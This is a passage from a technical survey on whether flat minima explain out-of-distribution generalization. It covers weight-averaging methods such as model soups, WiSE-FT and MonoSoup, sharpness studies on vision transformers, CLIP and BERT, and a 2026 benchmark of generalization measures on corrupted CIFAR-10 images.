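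It is less clear how similar the networks should be. In the soup experiments, averaging gained more when the angle between the two fine-tuning updates (the changes from the pretrained weights) was larger. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, report nearly the opposite. They merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 networks from the same collection using Model Stock, a rule that averages two updates and multiplies the result by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The rule keeps two thirds of the average when the cosine is 0.5, but less than a fifth when it is 0.1. Many pairs got worse on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and only well-aligned pairs improved on both.

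The two results may be compatible. Wortsman and colleagues left out networks trained with high learning rates and compared each average with the mean accuracy of its two members, while the later study kept all the networks and compared each average with the better member. Some difference between updates may help as long as both networks are good and remain in the same basin.

### Sharpness along the interpolation path

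WiSE-FT does not always improve on the original CLIP. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) tested whether sharpness predicts when it will. It used nine versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ImageNet-A as the only shifted test set. It counted a path from the original CLIP to a fine-tuned version as a failure if no point on the path beat the original on ImageNet-A.

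Abdollahpoorrostam's first measure was adaptive average-case sharpness, computed on ImageNet-A images instead of training images. Networks that were flatter by this overall measure were consistently less accurate, contrary to the flatness hypothesis. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found no strong link between flatness and OOD accuracy in a larger study of 72 CLIP models.

The negative relation is hard to interpret because the perturbation size, ρ = 1, is so large. By the paper's definition, the noise on each weight then has a standard deviation equal to the weight's own size, so about one weight in six changes sign. This is far outside the immediate neighbourhood of the weights. If noise this large brings every network to about the same loss, those with a higher initial loss will look flatter because their loss has less room to rise. For example, if the noise raises every network's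 loss to 7, a network that starts at 2 has a sharpness of 5, while a worse one that starts at 3 has a sharpness of only 4.

The study then looked at individual layers. To find layers that cause trouble, Abdollahpoorrostam kept the original CLIP weights everywhere except in one layer and interpolated that layer alone. A layer is a "straggler" if the loss along this path rises above the average loss of the original and fine-tuned networks. Layer-wise sharpness is a separate measurement:

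1. Add noise to one layer of the fine-tuned network.
2. Interpolate the whole network between the original CLIP and this noisy version.
3. Record how much the noise changes the loss at each point on the path.

The paper shows this measurement for four networks, two whose paths failed and two whose paths gave large gains. Both networks whose paths failed had at least one layer with near-zero sharpness. The successful networks also had such a layer, but it appeared at the point on the path where accuracy peaked, after which accuracy declined. Abdollahpoorrostam concludes that near-zero sharpness in a single layer marks a straggler and predicts where interpolation stops helping. If this is right, a very flat layer is a bad sign, contrary to the usual hypothesis.

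Four networks are far too few to establish this. A CLIP network has dozens of layers, so finding at least one with low sharpness is not surprising. The paper also gives no correlation coefficient. The definition of sharpness may produce part of the pattern. On a failed path, the best point is the original CLIP, where the fine-tuned network has zero weight. Noise in the fine-tuned network has no effect there, so every layer's sharpness is exactly zero.

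In a follow-up test, Abdollahpoorrostam set a random half of the weights to zero in the straggler layers of two failed networks before interpolating. This prevented the collapse in accuracy along the path, which suggests that those layers matter. But Abdollahpoorrostam did not prune other layers for comparison, so the benefit could come from weakening any part of the fine-tuned network. Measuring layers separately is still reasonable, because an overall average can hide one bad layer, but the approach would need testing on many more networks and shifts, with the sharpness threshold fixed in advance.

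### MonoSoup: one fine-tuned network

Soups require dozens of training runs. In 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proposed MonoSoup, which edits a single fine-tuned network without using any data. For each layer, it takes the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights and splits it by singular value decomposition into a few strong directions and many weak ones. It then multiplies the two parts by different factors:

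λ_weak = r + (1 − r) · c, and λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

where r is the squared ratio of the largest singular value in the weak part to the largest overall, and c is the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole update. Suppose the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the first two count as strong. Then r is 0.06 and c is 0.30, so the weak part keeps about 35% of its size and the strong part 65%.

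Because the factors add up to 1, the edited update is never longer than the original. MonoSoup is thus a more selective version of WiSE-FT, which would shrink both parts by the same amount. The next table compares the methods on a small CLIP model fine-tuned from the zero-shot classifier.

| Method | Fine-tuned networks needed | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
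| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |

MonoSoup gains 6.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning on shifted images, but WiSE-FT gains 5.8. The comparison probably favours WiSE-FT slightly, since in a companion table Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose its α by accuracy on the shifted sets. On four networks from the soup collection, neither method was consistently better. The network that did worst on shifted images scored 36.7%, which WiSE-FT raised to 45.2% and MonoSoup to 44.2%.

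MonoSoup improved accuracy on shifted images for all 70 networks in the collection. It also helped a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning on English mathematics problems had lowered the model's average score on similar problems in eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. The largest gain was in English, so the method did more than recover performance lost in other languages.

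Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues mention in passing that averaging can find wider optima, but they don't measure sharpness. Instead, they compare the deepest block's features on ImageNet-A with those of the pretrained network, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The fine-tuned network that did best on shifted images scored 0.92, and the one that did worst scored 0.67. MonoSoup raised the lower score to 0.71. This suggests that networks generalize better when they keep more of the pretrained features, though the evidence comes from two networks.

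### Searching for the best average

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, choose the average by trial. Their method needs the original CLIP, two fine-tuned versions and some validation images:

1. Average the two fine-tuned networks to get a third candidate.
2. Move each of the three candidates towards or away from the original CLIP by 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the distance, and keep the best version of each.
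3. Average the three results to get a fourth candidate, and repeat the search for all four with steps of 1% to 4%.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.

The search takes about 60 evaluations and no training, but its results depend heavily on the images used to guide it. The average over shifted datasets here covers only ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | Validation images | ImageNet | Average of three shifts |
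|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned network | none | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two | none | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
| Search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

When the search used only ImageNet images, it did worse than Model Stock on shifted images and barely better than the original CLIP. To score above 51%, it had to use a fifth of the images from one of the shifted sets, which is similar to "oracle" selection in DomainBed. But this selection also helped on other shifts. The network selected with sketches scored 35.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 32.4% for Model Stock.

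Buades and Lisani cite flat minima as motivation for weight averaging in general but do not measure flatness. They also don't compare their search with WiSE-FT, even though most of their candidates come from moving along a line to the original CLIP. The search loses accuracy on ImageNet and gains it on shifted images, as one would expect from just moving closer to the original CLIP.

### Flatness, ensembling and nearness

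Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, wrote that it "remains unclear" why averaging fine-tuned networks works so well. None of the CLIP experiments isolates the cause, but several support one explanation over another.

In the soup experiments, SAM did not help on shifted images, though it should have if flatness were enough. The table gives percentage accuracy for single networks, averaged over two random seeds, and for the soup of the same two networks.

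| Training | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, soup | Five shifts, single | Five shifts, soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 79.8 | 45.1 | 46.5 |
| SAM | 79.6 | 79.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 |

SAM raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on shifted images by 1.3 points. Averaging raised both, but it helped networks trained with SAM less than networks trained without it, as on DomainBed. Wortsman and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so these results are more direct evidence against SAM than against flatness.

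A second result can be explained without flatness. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, mixing the weights of two networks gives exactly the same outputs as mixing their predictions, so WiSE-FT is a prediction ensemble. It still improved accuracy on shifted images, where the original large CLIP model scored 73.4%, the network with a fine-tuned last layer 72.6%, and the halfway mixture 75.9%. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original classifier gave more clear-cut outputs on most shifted images and the fine-tuned one did so on ImageNet images, so when the two disagreed, the mixture tended to follow the one better suited to the data.

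Ensembling can't fully explain the gains from soups when fine-tuning changes all layers. In the soup experiments, the soup consistently beat the ensemble on shifted images, though the ensemble was ahead on ImageNet. A soup that only approximated an ensemble should not do this. Ensembling also typically improves calibration, but averaging the weights of up to 20 networks that differed only in their random seed did not.

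Being closer to the pretrained weights could explain this difference. Averaging shortens the update because parts that differ between networks cancel. The average of two equally long updates at right angles is 71% as long as either one, and the average of five is 45% as long. A soup is therefore usually closer to the original CLIP than its members are, whereas a prediction ensemble does not change its members' weights. Comparing a soup with single networks thus changes both how many networks contribute and how far the weights have moved.

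WiSE-FT with one fine-tuned network partly separates the effect of staying near the original CLIP from the effect of averaging several networks. In the MonoSoup comparison it scored 52.5% on shifted images, about the same as the uniform soup of 48 networks, so moving one network back towards the original CLIP is enough to match the soup's gain there. The soup was still 0.9 points better on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues likewise found in their own experiments that soups gave a better combination of the two accuracies than any point on the line between the original CLIP and a single fine-tuned network. Averaging several networks therefore seems to add something beyond nearness, and an ensemble effect is the obvious candidate.

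Distance alone doesn't determine robustness either. Adding the penalty λ‖w − w₀‖² to the fine-tuning loss also keeps the weights near the original CLIP, but no penalty strength matched WiSE-FT's best results. The original network's performance on the new images matters too, but mixing can help even when that performance is poor. On a set of video frames, the original network scored 95.8%, the fine-tuned network 66.5% and the halfway mixture 89.7%, so mixing recovered most of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the original scored only 15.5 out of 100 on a measure that weights all species equally. The fine-tuned network scored 39.9, and mixing in the much weaker original still raised this to 46.1.

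## The 2023 study of sharpness in transformers

SWAD, SAM and model soups all change more about a network than its flatness, so their gains can't show whether flatter networks do better on shifted data. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the sharpness of several hundred trained networks and comparing it with each network's error on ordinary and shifted test data. Their study, the broadest of its kind at the time, found that sharpness did not predict error in most settings. Among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones usually did worse on shifted images.

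Most of the networks were transformers, whereas earlier studies of sharpness had mostly used convolutional networks and small datasets. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or square patches of an image, and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each piece should influence the others.

### Two hypotheses

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two versions of the claim that flat networks generalize well. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error, which would suggest that flatness may cause low error. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too, which would make flatness sufficient but not necessary for low error.

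The weak hypothesis can hold without a correlation between sharpness and test error. Suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and test errors of 20%, 32%, 30% and 21%. The flattest network has the lowest error, but ranking them by sharpness puts only three of the six pairs in the right order, so Kendall's τ is 0. Testing the weak hypothesis therefore requires looking at the flattest networks individually.

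Even if sharpness and error were unrelated, chance alone would produce values of τ between about −0.2 and 0.2 in a sample of 50 to 72 networks.

### Measuring sharpness fairly

The study compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because different loss landscapes have no common scale for flatness. The networks could differ in training settings such as learning rate or data augmentation, but the study always measured sharpness on the unaltered training examples.

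The main measure was a version of adaptive worst-case sharpness that limits the change to each weight separately. With ρ = 0.002, every weight can change by up to 0.2% of its size. For the large networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples in eight batches, searched for the worst weight perturbation for each batch with 20 gradient steps, and averaged the results. They also measured average-case sharpness, using 100 random perturbations per batch.

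Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's raw outputs, known as logits. If there are three classes and the logits are (3, 0, 0), the usual loss for the first class is 0.095. Doubling the logits to (6, 0, 0) leaves the predicted class unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.005, and sharpness tends to fall with it. Logit normalization removes this effect by dividing the logits f₁, …, f_K for each example by their standard deviation:

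f̃ₖ = fₖ / √[(1/K) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²]

where f̄ is the mean of the K logits. Both (3, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) become (2.12, 0, 0), so the two classifiers have the same loss and the same sharpness. The study reports results with and without normalization, and the choice often changes the sign of the correlation.

### Vision transformers trained on ImageNet

The first group was 56 vision transformers that Steiner and colleagues had published in 2021. They shared one architecture and covered every combination of seven augmentation settings, two weight decay strengths, two learning rates, and training either with both dropout and stochastic depth (which skips random layers) or with neither. Their ImageNet error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, wide enough to test whether sharpness predicted it.

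The table gives τ between sharpness and test error for the middle of the three perturbation sizes. A positive value means flatter networks tended to make fewer errors.

| Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, normalized | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Worst-case, not normalized | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
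| Average-case, normalized | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Average-case, not normalized | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Normalized worst-case sharpness had practically no relation to error. It separated the networks trained with dropout and stochastic depth from the others, but the two clusters had similar errors. Within each cluster, networks with stronger weight decay performed better fairly consistently on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, but sharpness did not reflect this pattern.

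Normalized average-case sharpness is an exception to the study's negative conclusion. Its correlation with error was between 0.29 and 0.46 across all test sets and perturbation sizes. On sketches, τ was 0.43, which means that the sharper network had the higher error in about 71% of pairs. But some of the flattest networks by this measure had high errors on shifted images, so the weak hypothesis failed for those images.

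This positive correlation also disappeared when Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 54 transformers with the same architecture and settings that were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes. On the same shifted sets, τ was between −0.06 and −0.25 for normalized average-case sharpness and between −0.33 and −0.53 for normalized worst-case sharpness. When both groups were pooled, the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more accurate but had much higher worst-case sharpness.

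### CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet

The second group came from the model soup experiments of Wortsman and colleagues. It contained a small CLIP base model and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. The next table again gives τ between sharpness and error. It includes two perturbation sizes for average-case sharpness because the results differ so much between them.

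| Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, normalized | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Worst-case, not normalized | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Average-case, normalized, smallest size | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Average-case, normalized, largest size | −0.19 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
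| Average-case, not normalized, smallest size | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Average-case, not normalized, largest size | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.08 |

Worst-case sharpness was a poor predictor of ImageNet error, but its correlation with error on these four shifted sets was negative at every perturbation size, with or without normalization. On ImageNet-A, τ was −0.58, so the flatter model of a pair had the higher error 79% of the time. Abdollahpoorrostam later concluded that overall sharpness also fails to capture how well interpolated CLIP models do on shifted data.

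The average-case results are less consistent. At the largest perturbation size, the normalized measure correlated positively with error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The claim that flatter CLIP models do worse therefore fits the worst-case results and those for small random perturbations, but not every measure in the study.

### BERT and misleading word overlap

The language experiment used BERT, a transformer pretrained on English text. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 fine-tuned models at random.

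The shifted data came from HANS, which tests whether a network relies on superficial cues. In MNLI, a sentence often follows from another that contains all its words. HANS includes pairs for which this cue is wrong, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". This is close to a correlation shift, because word overlap predicts one answer in training and the opposite answer is correct for these pairs.

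All the networks did about equally well on MNLI, but their error rates on HANS pairs with the same words ranged from about 45% to 95%. Worst-case sharpness did not explain these differences. At the main perturbation size, its correlation (τ) was 0.04 on MNLI and between −0.07 and −0.24 on the three HANS categories.

That limit doesn't apply to average-case sharpness, for which τ on HANS ranged from −0.58 to 0.24. It was negative at every perturbation size for pairs with the same words, but positive for another category, in which the second sentence is a phrase from the first. For example, "If the lawyer called, the judge left" contains "the lawyer called" but doesn't imply it. A value of −0.58 is far outside what chance would normally produce with 50 networks, although the study tested many combinations of measure and test set. Flatness may have had some relation to the use of superficial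 cues, but the direction depended on the cue.

### Small networks on CIFAR-10

These results contradict earlier work such as that of Kwon and colleagues, who found a strong positive correlation on CIFAR-10. Possible reasons are that the newer networks were transformers, that their datasets were larger, and that many of them had not fitted their training data completely. The last could matter because, when the gradient isn't zero, worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly measures the slope of the loss instead of its curvature.

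To check these possibilities, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, SAM's perturbation size (including zero, which is ordinary training), data augmentation and mixup. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%, then tested them on ordinary and corrupted images. The table shows the results for adaptive worst-case sharpness at the smallest perturbation size for each architecture.

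| Networks | Logits | τ, ordinary images | τ, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | normalized | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | not normalized | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformer | normalized | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Vision transformer | not normalized | −0.68 | −0.63 |

None of the three reasons is enough on its own. Even ResNets trained almost to zero error on a small dataset showed no consistent relation between sharpness and error. The sign of the correlation also depended on the perturbation size. Allowing weight changes of 0.8% instead of 0.1% changed the correlation between unnormalized sharpness and error on corrupted images from −0.42 to 0.24. The study tested 12 definitions of sharpness, with several perturbation sizes for each, and none predicted error reliably for both architectures.

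Part of the explanation is that the overall correlation hides a pattern within groups. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks did have lower error on ordinary images, but sharpness did not correctly rank networks from different groups. For example, two networks trained without augmentation might have sharpness 1 and 2 and errors of 6% and 7%, while two trained with it have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 4% and 5%. The flatter network is better within each group, but augmentation makes networks both sharper and more accurate, so the overall τ would be −0.33.

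On corrupted images, the groups overlapped and the pattern was weaker. The transformers mostly did not show this pattern even on ordinary images, and the flattest of them never had the lowest error.

### The learning-rate confound

Adaptive sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, with higher rates giving lower sharpness for both architectures on CIFAR-10, especially within groups of models trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings. The fine-tuned CLIP models showed the same relation. Other researchers had already established a similar link for ordinary sharpness, which arises because gradient descent with large steps is unstable in steep basins.

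High learning rates tend to produce flatter models, but whether they improve generalization depends on the task. Flatness can therefore correlate positively with generalization in one setting and negatively in another. When a ResNet trains from random weights, the extra noise from large steps often improves generalization, so flatter networks tend to be more accurate. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, large steps move it further from its more robust pretrained features, so the flatter models lose more robustness.

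The learning rate explanation also fits the difference between ImageNet and the shifted sets. In the WiSE-FT experiments, the learning rate barely affected CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but had a large effect on its accuracy on shifted images. If the learning rate drives the correlation, sharpness should have little relation to error on ImageNet and a clear negative relation to error on shifted images, as in the CLIP results.

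The confound weakens some of the older evidence for flatness too. Batch size, momentum and, in many networks, weight decay also change the amount of noise in training. If a study varies several of these settings, its results may therefore all reflect the effect of noise rather than provide independent evidence that flatness matters.

Andriushchenko and colleagues offer this explanation of the CLIP results as a hypothesis. A better test would compare CLIP models with the same learning rate and different sharpness, but the random hyperparameter search didn't produce clear groups to compare. If the explanation is right, the negative correlation doesn't mean that flatness itself harms robustness. The learning rate can't explain the BERT results, however, because it was the same in every run.

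### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

A diagonal linear network is a very simple model that shows why there may be no single definition of sharpness that works for all data. For each of its d input features, the network multiplies two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, to get a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Its output is the linear prediction β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the curvature at a perfect fit is proportional to vᵢ² in the direction of uᵢ and to uᵢ² in the direction of vᵢ. Ordinary average-case sharpness then depends on the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all features, and worst-case sharpness depends on the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for any one feature. Rescaling the weights changes both measures without changing the predictions.

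To correct for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues scale the perturbations of each pair of weights. If the scale is √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) for uᵢ, its curvature becomes vᵢ² · |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| = |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|. The matching scale for vᵢ gives the same result. Up to constant factors, the two kinds of sharpness are then

average-case: |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|

worst-case: the largest |βᵢ|

A network with coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) has an average-case sharpness of 3, the sum of the absolute coefficients, and a worst-case sharpness of 3, the largest of them. A network with coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1) has an average-case sharpness of 4 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, so it is sharper by the first measure and flatter by the second. A small sum is a good sign if only a few features matter, and a small maximum is a good sign if all of them matter about equally. Which measure predicts test error therefore depends on the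 data.

The usual form of adaptive sharpness scales each perturbation by the weight's own size. Its average-case version depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 9 for the first network and 4 for the second. Changing only the scaling therefore reverses the average-case order of the two networks.

The algebra is only a guide, because with uncorrelated features only one set of coefficients gives a perfect fit. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 diagonal networks on a problem with many perfect fits. It had 200 features, and 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Average-case sharpness with the special scaling closely matched the sum of absolute coefficients and predicted test loss well, with a τ of about 0.8. Worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in the opposite order. The experimenters could choose a suitable measure because they knew in advance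 that few features mattered, but nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs and a vision transformer.

Theory for slightly more complex networks also suggests that the link between flatness and generalization depends on the data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies good generalization in some cases, but in others even some of the flattest networks generalize badly. They also concluded that lower sharpness is not the only reason methods such as SAM improve generalization.

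### What comparing finished networks can't settle

The 2023 study did not test whether making a given network flatter would make it more accurate. For example, lowering sharpness with SAM might always reduce a network's error by one point, while differences in learning rate change error by up to ten points and flatten the networks that do worst. Flatness would then correlate with high error across all the networks, even though flattening any one of them with SAM would reduce its error.

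The CIFAR-10 experiment used SAM as one of several settings to produce networks of varying sharpness, and reported the correlations for all of them together. Experiments that change the training method, such as those with SAM and FAD on DomainBed, come closer to testing cause and effect, though they change more than flatness. The 2023 study included no weight-averaged networks and none trained on several source domains, so it doesn't directly contradict the gains of SWAD or DiWA.

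The results are stronger evidence against using sharpness to choose between finished networks. Someone choosing among the 72 fine-tuned CLIP models without any shifted test images would usually have done worse by picking the flattest. To use sharpness well, they would need to know beforehand the sign of its correlation with generalization, which varied with the architecture, the pretraining, the test data and the definition of sharpness.

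### Correcting for the symmetries of attention

In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argued that adaptive sharpness had failed because it was the wrong measure for transformers. It accounts for rescaling individual weights, but attention allows many more changes that leave the network's outputs the same.

Attention compares two pieces of the input using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the comparison. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_Q G⁻¹ and W_K with W_K Gᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because G cancels. In the transformers that da Silva and colleagues tested, G has 64 rows and 64 columns, or 4,096 free entries. Simple rescaling covers only its 64 diagonal entries.

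Adaptive sharpness can change under such a replacement. Suppose the query and key weights are both (2, 0), so that their product is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, and the loss is the squared difference between that product and 4. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns each into (1.41, 1.41) and leaves the product at 4, so the network computes the same function. But with ρ = 0.1 and the original form of adaptive sharpness, the worst perturbation raises the loss to 0.34 before the rotation and 0.17 after it, so the rotation halves the measured sharpness.

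Da Silva and colleagues propose a measure called geodesic sharpness, which differs from adaptive sharpness in three ways:

1. It treats all attention weights that such a replacement connects as a single point, and ignores perturbations that only move between them.
2. It measures the size of a perturbation relative to the whole weight matrices instead of the individual weights.
3. It perturbs the weights along geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines in the resulting curved space. An exact calculation is impractical, so the method uses an approximation with one correction for curvature.

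Without the curvature correction, the approach leads back to existing adaptive measures. For weights outside the attention layers, the method still uses adaptive sharpness.

They tested two versions of the measure, which define distance differently, on the same 72 CLIP models, 35 of the BERT models and 50 new diagonal networks. The table gives τ between worst-case sharpness and the generalization gap (test error minus training error). For the diagonal networks, which fit their training data almost perfectly, the gap is the test loss.

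| Networks | Adaptive | Geodesic, version 1 | Geodesic, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT models on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correction strengthened the correlation in all three cases, so symmetry probably hid some of the relation between sharpness and generalization. But flatter networks generalized better, as the usual flatness hypothesis predicts, only among the BERT models. On ImageNet, the sharper CLIP model of a pair had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain why the correlation changes sign.

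The sign for diagonal networks is the easiest to understand. Most of the true coefficients in this problem were zero, so a good network concentrates on a few large ones, and large coefficients raise worst-case sharpness. For CLIP, the learning rate may again be responsible. Small rates give sharper models and probably also less overfitting, which would make the gap smaller. However, a network can have a small gap and still have a high test error if it fits its training data poorly.

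*Hide & Seek* does not settle the question for shifted data, because it reports results only on ordinary ImageNet images and on MNLI examples of the same kinds as those in training. Testing shifted data would require no new networks, since accuracies on the shifted image sets are already available for the 72 CLIP models and could be compared directly with geodesic sharpness. Comparing models with similar learning rates would also address the confound.

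More recent evidence from language models again links greater sharpness to better generalization, the opposite of what the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports on GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. With AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss. A measure based on the dynamics of training tracked generalization better. Because these networks did not start from pretrained weights, losing pretrained features can't explain the negative correlation.

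## The 2026 benchmark of flatness measures on corrupted images

The 2023 study found no reliable link between sharpness and error in transformers, and on shifted data sharper models often had lower error. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures computed on clean images can predict which small convolutional networks will do best on noisy ones. Flatter networks tended to have a smaller gap between their accuracy on training images and on noisy images, but the link was fairly weak and depended on the architecture and the definition of the gap.

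### Networks, images and measures

Nakai and colleagues trained nearly 13,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with three architectures: a three-layer network (SimpleCNN), a residual network (ResNetV2-32) and an older design called Network in Network (NiN). They varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed. For NiN, they also varied the depth and width.

The researchers tested each network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on two altered versions: CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P, which turns each image into a sequence of slightly perturbed frames. For CIFAR-10-P, the correlation tests used sequences of 31 frames with Gaussian noise. Both versions are diversity shifts because the correct labels stay the same.

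The benchmark compares 40 measures in six families: sharpness (12 measures), norms and margins (10), gradients (5), calibration (5), simple baselines such as the training loss (5), and information criteria, which penalize complexity (3). Every measure uses only the training data. The simplest sharpness measure is the rise in loss after SAM's uphill step, averaged over batches. Another adds random noise to the weights and multiplies the largest rise in loss by how far the weights have moved since the start of training. The input gradient, from the gradient family, measures how steeply the loss changes with the image rather than with the weights.

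### The averaged Kendall score

The first test ranks networks by each measure and by their accuracy gap, but only within groups in which a single setting varies. For a group s of n networks with measures μ and gaps g, Kendall's τ is

τ_s = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ sign(μᵢ − μⱼ) · sign(gᵢ − gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The final score, Ψ, is the mean of τ_s over all groups.

Suppose three networks differ only in learning rate. Their sharpness values are 1, 2 and 3, and their gaps are 20, 30 and 25 points. Sharpness ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If a second group, in which only weight decay varies, has a τ of 1, Ψ is the mean of the two, 0.67.

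Averaging within groups avoids a problem in the 2023 study, where differences between groups of CIFAR-10 networks hid a pattern within the groups. It doesn't remove the learning-rate confound, because the learning rate is one of the settings that vary within a group.

The table gives Ψ for the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on each kind of test image. A positive value for sharpness means flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps.

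| Network | Test images | Mean of 12 sharpness measures | Sharpness (SAM step) | Input gradient | Calibration error | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | clean | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| SimpleCNN | corrupted | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCNN | perturbed | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| ResNetV2-32 | clean | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
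| ResNetV2-32 | corrupted | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| ResNetV2-32 | perturbed | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| NiN | clean | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| NiN | corrupted | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| NiN | perturbed | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

On noisy images, sharpness has modest positive scores for all three architectures. A Ψ of 0.31 means sharpness ranked about 65% of pairs correctly, and a Ψ of 0.08 means about 54%, which is barely better than chance.

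On corrupted images, the best calibration measure did almost as well as the best sharpness measure, scoring 0.20 against 0.21 when averaged over the three architectures. For NiN, a simple margin scored highest of all 40 measures, at 0.44. It measures how narrowly the network classifies its hardest training images.

### Where the rankings reverse

For NiN, sharpness was almost unrelated to the gap on clean images but clearly related to it on noisy images. The correlations of the input gradient, calibration error and training loss with the gap all changed from negative to positive. Someone who tested these measures only on clean data would have rejected them or assumed the opposite relationship.

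Weight decay produced a similar reversal in all three architectures. When only weight decay varied, networks with lower sharpness tended to have larger gaps on clean images but smaller gaps on corrupted images. For ResNetV2-32, the correlation between sharpness and the gap was −0.22 on clean images and 0.30 on corrupted images.

Another reversal appears when one splits the gap into two parts:

training − corrupted = (training − clean) + (clean − corrupted)

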